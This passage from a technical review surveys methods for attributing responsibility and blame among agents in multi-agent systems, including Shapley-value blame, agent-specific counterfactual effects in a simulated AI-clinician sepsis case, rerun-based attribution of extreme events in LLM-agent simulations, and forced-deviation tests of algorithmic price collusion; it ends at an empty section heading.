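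Like the definition it builds on, the measure is sensitive to modelling choices. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes two voters who control blocks of 8 and 3 votes and support the same candidate. If the blocks are indivisible, the smaller voter can never affect the result and has a degree of responsibility of 0. If the larger voter could have split its block 4–4, the smaller voter's degree is 1/2, even though nothing that happened in the election is different.

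Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from *blame*, which they define as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected given what it knew before acting. Suppose one rifle in a firing squad of ten holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The shooter with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. An investigator may also assess blame using what an agent should have known. A doctor who never checked for a well-documented side effect has no blame given what they believed, but a great deal given what a competent doctor would have found out.

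### Blame for a team's average performance

In a sequence of decisions, unlike in one-step cases such as elections and firing squads, each action changes the situation in which the other agents choose their next actions. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies this with a *multi-agent Markov decision process*, a model in which several agents repeatedly observe a shared state and act. Their joint actions determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. The blame to be divided among the agents is the gap between the team's average reward and the best it could have achieved. A group's coalition value is the improvement its members could achieve by switching to the best policies available to them while the other agents keep theirs.

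Shapley values divide this gap exactly, but Triantafyllou and colleagues show that they can penalize an agent for improving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agent A can choose an ambitious plan, which scores 10 if agent B is careful and 0 if B is careless, or a safe plan, which scores 2 either way. B is careless. If A chooses the ambitious plan, the team scores 0, which is 10 below the best possible score, and the Shapley value assigns 1 point of that gap to A and 9 to B. If A switches to the safe plan, the team scores 2 and the gap shrinks to 8, but each agent is now assigned 4. A's blame rises from 1 to 4 even though its switch helped the team, because B can no longer raise the score to 10 unless A also changes its plan.

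Blaming each agent for the improvement it could have made alone avoids this problem but creates others. With the ambitious plan, A gets 2 and B gets 10, so the total blame is more than the team lost. With the safe plan, both get 0, because neither could have improved the result without the other. The Banzhaf index, which weights every coalition equally, can also assign too much blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a method that never penalizes improvement, but it leaves part of the loss unassigned. They also require that an agent's blame not rise merely because the investigator is unsure of the agents' policies. In their simulations, the methods that assigned more total blame were typically less robust to this uncertainty.

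### Effects that pass through other agents

Average performance explains little about a particular failure. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) therefore analyzes specific events within one run, adapting the definition of actual cause to agents that each see only part of the situation. Later work by the same group starts from a simpler quantity, the *total counterfactual effect* of an action. This is the expected outcome if the agent had acted differently in this run, minus the outcome that occurred.

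This number can mislead someone who wants to judge the agent. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic et al., 2024) describes an AI that recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and a clinician who can override it. The AI recommends treatment C and the patient dies. If the AI had recommended E, the patient would probably have lived. But perhaps E is no better than C, and the patient would have lived only because the clinician would have overridden E and chosen another treatment.

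An *agent-specific effect* isolates the part of the effect that passes through chosen agents, here the clinician. Its calculation compares three versions of the run:

1. In the changed run, the AI recommends E and everyone reacts.
2. In the actual run, the AI recommends C.
3. In the mixed run, the AI recommends C and its later recommendations stay as recorded, but the clinician acts throughout as in the changed run.

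The clinician's agent-specific effect is the outcome of the mixed run minus the actual outcome. An older measure, the *path-specific effect*, uses only two versions and lets the clinician react to the AI's recorded later actions. In the group's simulations, the path-specific effect was sometimes nonzero even when the clinician never overrode the AI, while the agent-specific effect was correctly zero.

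These indirect effects can be large. In simulations where the clinician had fairly high trust in the AI, Triantafyllou and colleagues examined alternative AI recommendations that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. For nearly 40 percent of them, the clinician-specific effect exceeded 0.75. The analysis covered only failed treatments and unusually consequential changes, so the figure does not describe ordinary recommendations.

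### Splitting the total effect

Agent-specific effects leave open how much of the total passes through the environment. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove that

total counterfactual effect = total agent-specific effect − reverse state-specific effect.

The *total agent-specific effect* is how the outcome would have changed if the original action had stayed in place but all agents had later acted as they would after the alternative. The *reverse state-specific effect* is how the outcome changes when we start from the run with the alternative action and undo that action's direct influence on the environment, while keeping everyone's later actions from that run. If that influence was helpful, undoing it makes the outcome worse, so the reverse effect is negative and subtracting it adds to the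 total effect.

In one simulated sepsis case, a clinician and an AI treated a patient who did not recover. At step 10, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation, and the patient received mechanical ventilation. If the clinician had overridden the recommendation and given vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), the treatment would have had an 82 percent chance of success.

| Treatment that affects the patient at step 10 | Later decisions by clinician and AI | Chance of success |
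|---|---|---|
| Ventilation | As recorded | 0 |
| Ventilation | As they would be after vasopressors | about 0.374 |
| Vasopressors | As they would be after vasopressors | about 0.82 |

The total agent-specific effect is the change from the first row to the second, 0.374, or 45.6 percent of the total. The reverse state-specific effect is the change from the third row back to the second, 0.374 − 0.82 = −0.446. Subtracting it from the total agent-specific effect adds 0.446, the remaining 54.4 percent, which is the part of the effect that occurs through the patient's state.

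Triantafyllou and colleagues then divide the 0.374 between the clinician and the AI with a Shapley value, in which the coalitions are the sets of agents allowed to react. The AI's reactions receive the larger share, about 0.22 of the total effect, and the clinician's own reactions receive about 0.16. They suggest that if a clinician could not be expected to foresee how the AI would respond, the clinician should bear 73.5 percent of the blame for the decision.

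Both the theorem and these percentages depend on the order of the comparison. We could instead have changed the patient's treatment first, keeping all later decisions as recorded, and then changed the decisions. Those two steps would also add up to 0.82, but the shares may differ. If the patient could recover only with both vasopressors and different later decisions, the whole effect would be attributed to the patient's state under the published order and to the agents under the other. This is another case of joint necessity, in which the theorem assigns the effect by convention. The 54.4 percent therefore does not measure what vasopressors would have achieved if nobody had reacted to them.

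### A team with a language model as planner

In the second experiment, two actors trained by reinforcement learning collect colored objects on a grid and deliver them for a reward. A Llama 2 language model, the Planner, tells them what to pick up and where to take it. Some cells impose a random penalty, which is smaller for an actor carrying an object of the matching color. In the recorded run, both actors deliver pink objects, and the team earns 183.2. Triantafyllou and colleagues then force the second actor to disobey and pick up a green object, and the Planner sends that actor to the green delivery point. In one sampled version of this run, the team earns 199.0 because lower penalties outweigh the green object's lower value.

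The second actor gets all of the agent-specific effect. The first actor gets none because it behaves as before. The Planner also gets none, even though it changed its instruction, because it cannot act on the grid directly. By definition, the calculation sets each actor's moves from outside, so a message that works only by changing those moves cannot change the result. Any agent that only sends messages to other agents would therefore get zero for its reactions. In contrast, the Planner in the earlier data-analysis team received 20 of the 90 points because removing it also changed what the others did. An investigator who wants to know whether a coordinating LLM agent mattered should therefore change that agent's own action. When the group did this by forcing the Planner to ask for the green object, the total effect was the same as before, and all of it passed through the second actor's response.

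The method divides the part of the effect that runs through the environment among the states, according to how much each state's chance element contributes to uncertainty about the effect. In the grid, only the four states in which the second actor crosses penalty cells receive shares. In the sepsis case, the patient's state at step 13 receives nearly all of this part of the effect. These shares show where an investigator's prediction is least certain, so a state that passed on a large effect with complete certainty would receive no share.

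The experiments involve a handful of agents and at most a few dozen steps. The agents must make new decisions in every sampled run, and on the grid the language model took more than 90 percent of the computing time.

### Counterfactuals that data cannot settle

The sepsis figures depend on how the same patient, with the same luck, would have responded to a different treatment, which no amount of data can reveal. For example, two treatments, A and B, might each save half of all patients. In one model, the same patients recover under either treatment. In another, each patient recovers under exactly one of the two. Both models predict the same recovery rates in every hospital record and every randomized trial. But for a patient who died on treatment A, the first model implies that B would have failed too, and the second implies that B would have worked.

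A quantity is *identifiable* if all causal models with the same structure that fit the data give it the same value. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that agent-specific effects are not identifiable in general, and note that data from interventions would not help. They therefore assume *noise monotonicity*, which means that the possible values of each variable can be ranked so that a higher noise value never produces a lower-ranked result, whatever the circumstances. In the example of the two treatments, the model that satisfies this assumption is the one in which the same patients recover under both. If the first treatment saved 50 percent of patients and the second saved 90 percent, a patient who died on the first would, under this assumption, have had an 80 percent chance of surviving on the second. Without the assumption, any figure from 80 to 100 percent would fit the data.

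Observation cannot confirm the assumption of noise monotonicity, because a noise-monotonic model can reproduce the observed behavior of any system in this framework. The method also needs a ranking for each variable, and the eight combinations of drugs and ventilation have no obvious order. In a simulation of six agents moving through a graph, where the group knew the true model, using the wrong ranking sometimes produced substantial errors. They did not know the true model in the sepsis simulator, so they repeated the analysis with five other rankings and found similar average patterns. This gives some confidence in the averages, but every version assumes noise monotonicity, so the comparison cannot show how much the 0.374 for one patient would change without it.

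A further assumption is that the noise terms are independent of each other. This would fail if, for example, two trading agents both read a news feed that is missing from the record. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that real systems often break such assumptions, and suggest reporting a range of possible effects instead of a single number. However, the shares might then no longer add up to the total.

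The problem is smaller when the investigator has an agent's code and random seeds. Rerunning an LLM agent with the same seed and a different message shows what it would have replied, without any assumption about its noise. Investigators still need such an assumption for patients, markets and agents that belong to someone else.

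## Experiments that remove, replace or replay agents

An investigator who can rerun the whole system can test how it would have behaved without a particular agent by replacing that agent, running the system again and comparing the outcomes. Many methods do this, but they differ in whether they replace the agent for the whole run or for only one action, and in what they replace it with. Most average the changes in outcome over many reruns, usually to compute Shapley values.

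The result also depends on what the other agents do during the rerun. Suppose we set profnath's price to $100 on the fifth day of the climb. If bordeebook's program recalculates its price, it charges $127.06 that day and the climb restarts from there. If we instead *replay* bordeebook's recorded prices, the book still reaches $23.7 million, and profnath seems to have had no influence. Replay takes little compute because the agents make no new decisions, but it leaves out every effect that one agent has by changing another's decisions.

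### Removing agents from whole games

In *Collective eXplainable AI*, Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021) use an early version of this design for MARL. They divide the team's total reward in a game among the agents. To estimate one agent's Shapley value, they draw a random group of teammates, play one game with the agent and one without it, and record the difference in reward. They average up to 1,000 differences per agent. The agents choose their moves again in every game, so the estimate includes their reactions to each other.

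In one environment, three predators chase a faster prey. Predators with the same speed still caught the prey at different rates after training, and those that caught it more often had higher Shapley values. When Heuillet and colleagues gave the predators speeds of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0, the faster predators had higher values. In the equal-speed test, the sampled estimates were within about 5 percent of the exact values on average. In the test with different speeds, the average error was 8 percent for the two faster predators and 53 percent for the slowest, whose exact value was close to zero. Because three predators form only eight groups, sampling took 6,000 games per model, not many fewer than the 8,000 needed for the exact calculation.

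The other environment, Harvest, has six agents that collect apples from trees that stop producing once they are bare. Five agents had similar Shapley values. The sixth, which wandered around the map without picking apples and sometimes hit the border, had a value near zero. When the researchers removed this agent, the team's reward stayed at about 450 and the other agents' values barely changed. This is good evidence for the method, because the result matched what the agent's near-zero value had implied. The calculation is slow. With five agents and 1,000 samples each, it took about ten hours on a six-core processor, or 3.6 seconds per game.

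Heuillet and colleagues also tried different substitutes for a missing agent. In Harvest, switching from an idle substitute to a randomly acting one changed their values by 73.1 reward units on average. An equal sixth of the team's reward would be about 75, so this change is almost as large as a typical agent's whole contribution. They prefer the idle substitute because random agents strip trees and run into borders. They also note that their values are averages over many games, so they can't explain a single game or action.

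*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) combines Shapley values with a learned model of how the other agents and the environment respond, a measure of synergy, and plain-language explanations. The tests cover grid navigation, landmark coverage, pursuit and traffic lights, with two or three agents per task. The 90 episodes took 3.18 seconds on an ordinary processor. This is weak evidence of how fast the method would run on larger systems, because two or three agents form only four or eight coalitions. The program samples 12 to 15 coalitions, more than exist. The paper's longer runtimes for rival methods are estimates based on other publications.

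The results are also hard to interpret. Seven of the ten agents received negative scores, meaning that the team would have done better if they had acted at random. Weinberg describes the traffic lights' contributions as positive in one passage, but the results table gives all three negative scores. A more basic problem is that the synergy index can be positive when a team does worse than the sum of its members' solo outcomes. The index subtracts that sum from the team's outcome, then divides by the larger of the two. If a team scores −60 and the solo outcomes add up to −40, the index is −20 divided by −40, or +0.5. The landmark task, with an average outcome of −73.4, has an index of 0.461. Weinberg takes this to mean that the team did 46 percent better than the sum of its members, but by the printed formula it did worse.

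### Methods that need no reward or no rerun

In *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025) study the effects of agents' actions without a reward signal. They need only the agents' policies, which give the probability that each agent would choose each action in a given situation. Their idea is that a helpful action often makes teammates more certain about what to do. For example, if one agent steps on a key that opens a teammate's path, the teammate becomes more likely to take that path.

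Agents in these games choose their moves at the same time, but the method applies the moves one by one in a random order. After each move, it recalculates the policies of the agents that have yet to move. Suppose a teammate gave each of four moves a probability of 25 percent before another agent's move was applied, and afterward gives one move 85 percent and the others 5 percent each. The teammate's uncertainty, measured as entropy, has fallen from 2 bits to about 0.85, so the agent that just moved gets a credit of about 1.15 bits. An agent's *Intended Cooperation Value* is the average of its credits. A related score measures whether an action brings the agents' policies closer together.

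Selmonaj and colleagues tested whether greater certainty indicates success by comparing these credits with the trained agents' own estimates of future reward. The two mostly agreed over 500 episodes of a foraging game in which three agents have to surround the same apple. But in 500 episodes of tag, an approaching predator made the prey more certain about what to do, presumably to flee, while the prey's expected reward fell. They also analyzed 50 simulated football matches of 3,000 steps each. In one match, teammates made the striker more certain just before a goal, but on average neither teammates nor opponents noticeably affected the certainty of the player with the ball. The credits can therefore show that one agent influenced another, but an analyst has to know the game to tell whether the influence helped.

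This analysis can use recorded games instead of full reruns. The number of possible orders still grows quickly with the number of agents, so Selmonaj and colleagues sample one order per step. In complex games, they also have to reconstruct intermediate positions in which only some agents have moved.

*Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shefin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the agent in which a failure started. A small fault in one agent can become a large one in a more sensitive teammate, so the teammate may look unstable first. The method slightly changes each agent's observations and flags the first agent whose preference for its current action shifts more sharply than is normal for that agent. It then looks for an earlier source using the *critic*, a network that estimates future reward from the situation and all the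 agents' actions. The critic's derivatives indicate which teammate's actions most affect the flagged agent, and whether small deviations grow or fade.

The tests used 500 episodes of Simple Spread, a coordination game with three or five agents, and 100 episodes of the strategy game StarCraft II. The method identified the true source in 88.2 to 99.4 percent of cases. Random guessing would be right 33 percent of the time with three agents and 20 percent with five. Shefin and colleagues assume that each failure has a single source, so the method does not cover faults that hit two agents at once. It also requires derivatives of the agents' networks and of a critic, which outsiders cannot get for most commercial LLM agents. These derivatives reflect what the critic has learned, which may differ from how the environment would respond. As a partial check, the researchers disturbed the system in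 states that were influential according to the critic, and the instability lasted significantly longer.

### Tracing an extreme event to single actions

In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) calculate a Shapley value for every action in a single simulation run, so their scores apply to one event. They use three simulations with LLM agents.

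| Simulation | Agents | Average steps | Measure of risk | Safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 10 | 33.8 | Variance of inflation forecast errors | Work and consume at a rate of 0.8 |
| Stock market | 10 | 27.2 | Variance of forecast errors for market returns | Hold |
| Social network | 20 | 20.6 | Variance of the agents' beliefs | Neither post nor react |

An extreme event occurs when the risk exceeds a threshold that experts have chosen. Experts also choose the safe actions. Tang and colleagues ran each simulation with five language models, all now much less capable than the strongest systems, and collected five runs with an extreme event for each combination of simulation and model.

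To find the value of a set of actions, they replay the actions in the set and replace every other action with the safe one. Prices, wages or beliefs then evolve by the simulation's usual rules. The set's value is the final risk minus the risk in a run where every action is safe. They estimate the Shapley values from 1,000 random orders of the actions. An economy run has about 338 actions, so explaining one event takes about 338,000 reruns. The reruns need no calls to a language model, because every action is either recorded or a fixed substitute. If the agents decided again in each rerun, one event would require tens of millions of calls. But because they don't decide again, a trader whose sale leads nine others to sell gets credit only for its own effect on the price.

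To test the sampling, Tang and colleagues shrank the economy and market simulations to four agents and five steps. Each then had 20 actions and about a million coalitions, few enough to calculate exact Shapley values. With 1,000 sampled orders, the average cosine similarity between the estimated and exact scores was at least 0.99, where 1 means the scores have the same proportions. The full simulations have about 14 to 21 times as many actions, too many to calculate exact values for comparison.

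Adding up the scores for each step indicates when the risk arose. In the economy, the scores reached 90 percent of the threshold before the event, with an average of 46 to 79 percent of the run remaining. In the market, 3 to 22 percent of the run remained, and in the social network, less than 2 percent remained.

### The deletion test

Tang and colleagues check their scores by replacing the three or ten highest-scoring actions with safe ones and measuring how far the final risk falls. They compare their scores with random scores, with scores from two methods that use an LLM judge, and with *leave-one-out*, which scores each action by how much the risk falls when only that action is made safe. They name their leave-one-out method after AgenTracer, which trains a model to find decisive errors, but they calculate the scores directly instead of training a model.

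In the 30 comparisons (three simulations, five models and two deletion sizes), Shapley scores produced the largest reduction in 24 and leave-one-out in the other six. In the market simulation, deleting the ten actions chosen by Shapley score, out of roughly 270, cut the risk by 51 to 78 percent. Deleting the ten chosen by the judges had effects ranging from a 5 percent fall to a 9 percent rise.

| Simulation and model | Actions deleted | Fall in risk, Shapley | Fall in risk, leave-one-out |
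|---|---|---|---|
| Market, Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 17.0% | 44.9% |
| Market, Qwen-Plus | 3 | 52.8% | 65.1% |
| Social network, GPT-4o mini | 3 | 17.9% | 22.2% |
| Social network, Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 11.9% | 19.0% |
| Social network, Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 25.5% | 32.7% |
| Social network, Qwen-Plus | 3 | 4.6% | 7.4% |

Five of these six cases involve only three deletions, which makes sense because leave-one-out measures the effect of deleting one action from the full run, and deleting three is not very different. Leave-one-out does worse when many actions have overlapping effects, like the two commands that deleted the database table. But it needs only about 340 reruns for an economy event, a thousandth of what the Shapley scores need. An investigator looking for two or three suspicious actions might try it first, although the Shapley scores did better in all ten comparisons in the economy, usually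 by a wide margin.

The test uses the same safe actions, replay and risk measure as the attribution, so it shows that the scores predict the effect of substituting those actions in the replay, but not that they are faithful in general. It cannot show whether holding is a fair stand-in for what a trader would otherwise have done, or how the other traders would have reacted.

The comparison with the LLM judges is also uneven. The judges' prompts, as printed, give the baseline's risk but don't describe the safe actions. One prompt for the social network also includes a penalty for extreme beliefs that isn't in the actual risk measure. The judges' poor results are therefore weak evidence of how well they would find a faulty step in an ordinary failed task. A smaller problem is that the market results for deletions of three actions are identical for GPT-4o mini and Claude-3-Haiku to two decimal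 places across all five methods, which looks like a copying error.

### Do a few agents drive extreme events?

Tang and colleagues conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives extreme events. They take the absolute value of each agent's total score and calculate a Gini coefficient, which is often above 0.4. The coefficient is 0 when all agents contribute equally and approaches 1 when a single agent contributes everything. They also report that agents tend to raise or lower risk together, based on a synchronization score that is often above 0.3. To calculate this score, they divide the absolute value of the agents' combined contribution at each step by the sum of their absolute contributions, then average over steps.

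Both numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what chance alone would produce. Tang and colleagues don't report chance levels, so we calculated them. We assume that every action's score is an independent draw from the same normal distribution centered on zero, so no agent differs systematically from the others. With many agents, the Gini coefficient would be √2 − 1, or about 0.41. With *N* agents, it would be roughly (*N* − 1)/*N* times that, or 0.37 for ten agents and 0.39 for twenty. The synchronization score would be about 1/√*N*, or 0.32 for ten agents and 0.22 for twenty. The ranges below cover the averages for the five language models.

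| Simulation | Reported Gini | Gini by chance | Reported synchronization | Synchronization by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 0.46–0.61 | 0.37 | 0.37–0.60 | 0.32 |
| Market | 0.43–0.51 | 0.37 | 0.25–0.35 | 0.32 |
| Social network | 0.33–0.40 | 0.39 | 0.42–0.73 | 0.22 |

The claim that few agents drive events has clear support in the economy, weaker support in the market and none in the social network. The claim about synchronization is well supported in the social network, reasonably well supported in the economy and poorly supported in the market, where the scores are about what chance would produce. A Gini coefficient of 0.37 is weaker evidence of concentration than it may appear, because with ten agents and pure noise, the three largest contributors would still account for a little over half of the total.

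These chance levels are only a rough guide. Tang and colleagues selected runs with high risk, so the scores have to add up to a large positive number. This alone makes the agents look more synchronized, and it would also lower the Gini coefficient expected by chance. The social network's figures therefore don't prove that its risk was evenly spread. A few very large scores would instead raise the Gini coefficient, making some agents stand out even if every agent was equally likely to take a dangerous action. A better test would rerun the simulation with new random seeds and check whether the same agents get the highest scores.

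Tang and colleagues also report that agents with large contributions tend to be unstable, meaning that their scores vary a lot from step to step. But an agent with one very influential action and many unimportant ones will have both a large total and a large variation, and the correlation is weak or absent for some models in the social network, where it ranges from −0.13 to 0.65. They also report that a few types of behavior contribute most of the risk, with Gini coefficients of 0.51 to 0.75. These are well above chance, but the reason may be that agents choose some behaviors more often, which gives those behaviors more scores to add up.

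The deletion test is better evidence that risk is concentrated, although it concerns actions rather than agents. By that test, fewer than 4 percent of the actions in the market accounted for more than half of the risk. In the social network, deleting the top ten actions reduced the risk by only 9 to 40 percent.

### Limits of rerunning a system

All the rerun methods require a system that someone can reset. Researchers can restart a simulated market as often as they like, but nobody can restore a real exchange to its state before a crash. A trading firm may be able to rerun its own program, but it won't have its competitors' code. It can simulate the missing parts, but the attribution will then be only as reliable as the simulation.

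Reruns also create situations that the agents had not encountered before. In the simulated market, an agent sells by liquidating its current holdings. If the rerun replaces the agent's earlier purchase with a decision to hold, the agent may have nothing to sell when its recorded sale is replayed. In the social network, a recorded "like" may refer to a post that no longer exists. Agents that make new decisions during the rerun can also face unfamiliar situations, as the Analyst did when it received its first empty query result.

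The simulated economy shows how much these artificial situations can affect the results. When Tang and colleagues replaced three randomly chosen actions with safe ones in the Qwen-Plus runs, the final risk *rose* by 86 percent. Even replacing the three actions with the highest Shapley scores raised it by 32 percent. The risk measure responds to sudden changes in inflation, so a safe action inserted into a turbulent run may act as another shock.

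The remaining limit is the amount of computation required. The number of reruns grows in proportion to the number of actions, and longer runs take longer to repeat, so doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples the work. With 1,000 orders, a team that takes 10,000 actions would need ten million reruns. An investigator can reduce this by scoring groups of actions, such as everything one agent did in an hour, but the answer is less precise. Leave-one-out could also narrow the list of actions to examine before a full Shapley calculation, at the risk of missing actions with overlapping effects.

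## Forced-deviation experiments on pricing algorithms

Rerunning a system without one agent or action can show how much it mattered, but does not always reveal the mechanism. Research on pricing algorithms has concentrated on the mechanism because prices above the competitive level have several possible explanations, and the differences between them matter for competition law. The booksellers' loop could be identified from two published factors, but a pricing program that learns by trial and error ends up with a table of hundreds of responses that nobody wrote. Economists therefore disturb the program and trace what happens next.

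### Two sellers that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two sellers. In every period, each seller simultaneously chooses one of 15 prices, and a formula determines how much each sells. Each unit costs the seller 1. The competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more in that period by changing its own price, is about 1.47. Joint profit is highest at the monopoly price of about 1.93.

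Each seller uses *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table with an estimated long-run value for every price in every situation, where a situation is the pair of prices from the previous period. With 225 situations and 15 prices, the table has 3,375 cells. After each period, the seller updates the cell it has just used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the new situation)

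In the main experiment, the learning rate α is 0.15 and the weight on future profit, δ, is 0.95. The sellers begin by choosing prices at random and gradually shift to the prices with the highest estimated values. A session ends when neither seller's preferred prices have changed for 100,000 periods, which typically takes hundreds of thousands of periods or more. The sellers cannot communicate, and nobody instructs them to cooperate.

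Calvano and colleagues measure the outcome with the *profit gain*:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. It averaged 0.85 over 1,000 sessions of the main experiment and stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 across a wide range of learning and exploration settings. With four sellers, it was still 0.56.

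### The forced price cut

Two sellers might also charge high prices without colluding, because they have not discovered that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore use the economist Joseph Harrington's definition of collusion, which requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that gives firms a reason to keep prices high.

To look for such a scheme, they let a session settle and then force one seller to cut its price for one period, to the level that earns it the most in that period. Both sellers then follow their learned tables again. If both had been charging 1.78, the rival cuts its price about 13 percent in response, to roughly 1.54, and the deviating seller charges slightly more than that. Both prices then climb back, usually within five to seven periods.

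The demand formula shows why the price cut is unprofitable. When both sellers charge 1.78, each earns about 0.323 per period. If one cuts its price to about 1.61, its profit rises to 0.355, a gain of 0.032. If both then charge 1.54 in the next period, the seller that cut earns only 0.250, a loss of more than twice its gain. In the simulations, more than 95 percent of the forced cuts were unprofitable.

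Calvano and colleagues also trained sellers that could not punish or had little reason to fear punishment. Sellers with no memory of past prices made only modest extra profits, close to what the coarse price grid would produce by itself. When δ was 0.35, so that sellers cared much less about the future, the profit gain fell to 0.16. Across settings, profits tended to be higher where the rival cut its price more (correlation 0.76). Calvano and colleagues concluded that the sellers had learned genuine collusion.

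### How prices can stay high without a threat

Apparent collusion may instead arise because the sellers never explored enough to discover the benefits of undercutting. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which Q-learning sellers that explored enough showed no collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) summarizes another experiment by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, in which short-sighted sellers reached competitive prices once they also updated the values of prices they had not charged. *Artificial Intelligence* (Abada and Lambin, 2023) studied algorithms that operate batteries and also found that apparent collusion could come from imperfect exploration.

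*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) describes a different mechanism, called *spontaneous coupling*. In an example with invented numbers, two sellers each earn 3 when both charge a high price and 1 when both charge a low one. If one undercuts the other's high price, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. Neither seller remembers past prices, and each keeps only two estimates, one for each price.

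While both sellers charge the high price, a seller that occasionally tests the low price earns 4, so eventually one switches to it. The other soon follows, and both earn 1. Their estimates of the low price's profit fall, but their estimates for the high price hardly change because they now rarely charge it. The high price soon looks better again, and both return to it at nearly the same time. Neither seller threatens the other. Their errors are correlated because each seller's profit depends on both prices. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that this coupling disappears if each seller updates all its estimates at the same speed.

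This proves that high prices don't require punishment, but not that coupling explains Calvano and colleagues' 2020 result. Their sellers remember past prices, and removing that memory eliminated most of the extra profit.

### Observations that separate the explanations

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 new pairs of sellers in the same market, then stopped all learning and tested the finished tables. Their price index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. The index averaged 0.67, or a price of about 1.78.

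| Test | What to expect if sellers deter undercutting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Force one seller to *raise* its price | No need for punishment, although some punishment rules respond to any change | The rival cut its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs |
| Pair sellers from different sessions | Each seller keeps its rule, so prices stay fairly high | The index fell from 0.669 to 0.134 |
| Add a rival that answers any undercutting with competitive prices forever | The seller keeps its price high | 77 percent of sellers undercut within four periods |
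| Calculate the most profitable plan against the partner's table | No plan earns more than the learned one | The best plan earned 17.5 percent more on average |

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price wars follow price rises as well as cuts. They also found that algorithms may settle on outcomes worse than the competitive one and penalize departures from those too. These findings make the price wars look less like the defense of a cartel, but they aren't decisive, because a punishment rule may respond to any departure from the agreed prices, including a rise.

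The return to high prices is weaker evidence of cooperation than it appears. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, all 225 situations eventually led to the same price or cycle of prices, so the sellers would have returned after any disturbance. Even pairs with random tables returned in 70 percent of trials. Calvano and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2020, with 92 percent of their sessions returning from every possible situation, but they interpreted it as the sellers restarting cooperation.

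The low prices just after the cut may also have a simpler cause in how the algorithms were set up. Calvano and colleagues filled each starting table with the profits a seller would earn against a rival that priced at random. Against such a rival, the most profitable price on the grid is about 1.58. A seller that had learned nothing about a situation would therefore respond with a low price, and early training against a mostly random rival would reinforce that choice. In the published results, the average response was mostly between 1.5 and 1.6 whatever the starting price. Falling to the same level from a higher price is a larger percentage cut, so the correlation of 0.76 could largely result from how percentage cuts are calculated.

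The tests with unfamiliar partners show that the sellers did not learn a general strategy. They are weaker evidence about the original pairs, because a threat might work only between the two sellers that developed it. Calvano and colleagues had also switched partners, but they let the sellers keep learning. The profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered much of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

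The best-plan calculation matters most because it keeps each seller with its own partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirm that a one-period price cut is unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. But that test immediately returns the deviating seller to its old table, whose prices may be poorly suited to the new situation. A seller that cut its price and then followed a better plan could still profit. Both sellers were already playing their best response in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

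This appears to contradict the 2020 study, in which about half of the sessions were equilibria on the path the sellers followed, and sellers gave up an average of only 0.2 percent of the available profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation changed one choice at a time and otherwise kept the seller's old strategy. Calvano and colleagues write that they compared each strategy with a best response, but also that they solved a system of linear equations. The second statement fits the one-change calculation, because the equations for a fully optimal plan contain a maximum and are not linear. The two studies also trained the sellers differently, although five pairs trained under the original stopping rule could still gain 10.4 percent. Calculating fully optimal plans for the 2020 tables would settle the disagreement.

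### Where the dispute stands

*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) gives the punishment explanation some support. Frick used a more advanced algorithm that learns from many past observations at once and adjusts its estimates for nearby prices together. The algorithm could reach collusive prices in about 50,000 periods, and the punishments it learned made one-period deviations unprofitable in 36 percent of the cases tested. In the cases without effective punishment, profitable deviations typically gained only hundredths of a percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, however, consider one-period deviations too narrow a test.

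Strategies are easier to identify in simpler markets. The Q-learning algorithm in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) learned to punish a deviation for one period. In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful algorithms learned to repeat a choice after a good result and change it after a bad one. Q-learning can therefore learn punishments, and the dispute is about whether it did so in the larger market that produced the famous result. In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov found that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit the apparently collusive ones, which suggests that at least some high prices come from a failure to optimize.

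Both sides find that the algorithms set high prices and respond to a one-period price cut. The new evidence weakens the claim that this response deters a capable competitor from cutting prices, but it comes from one market design, and no one has yet published a reply.

### Sellers that use language models

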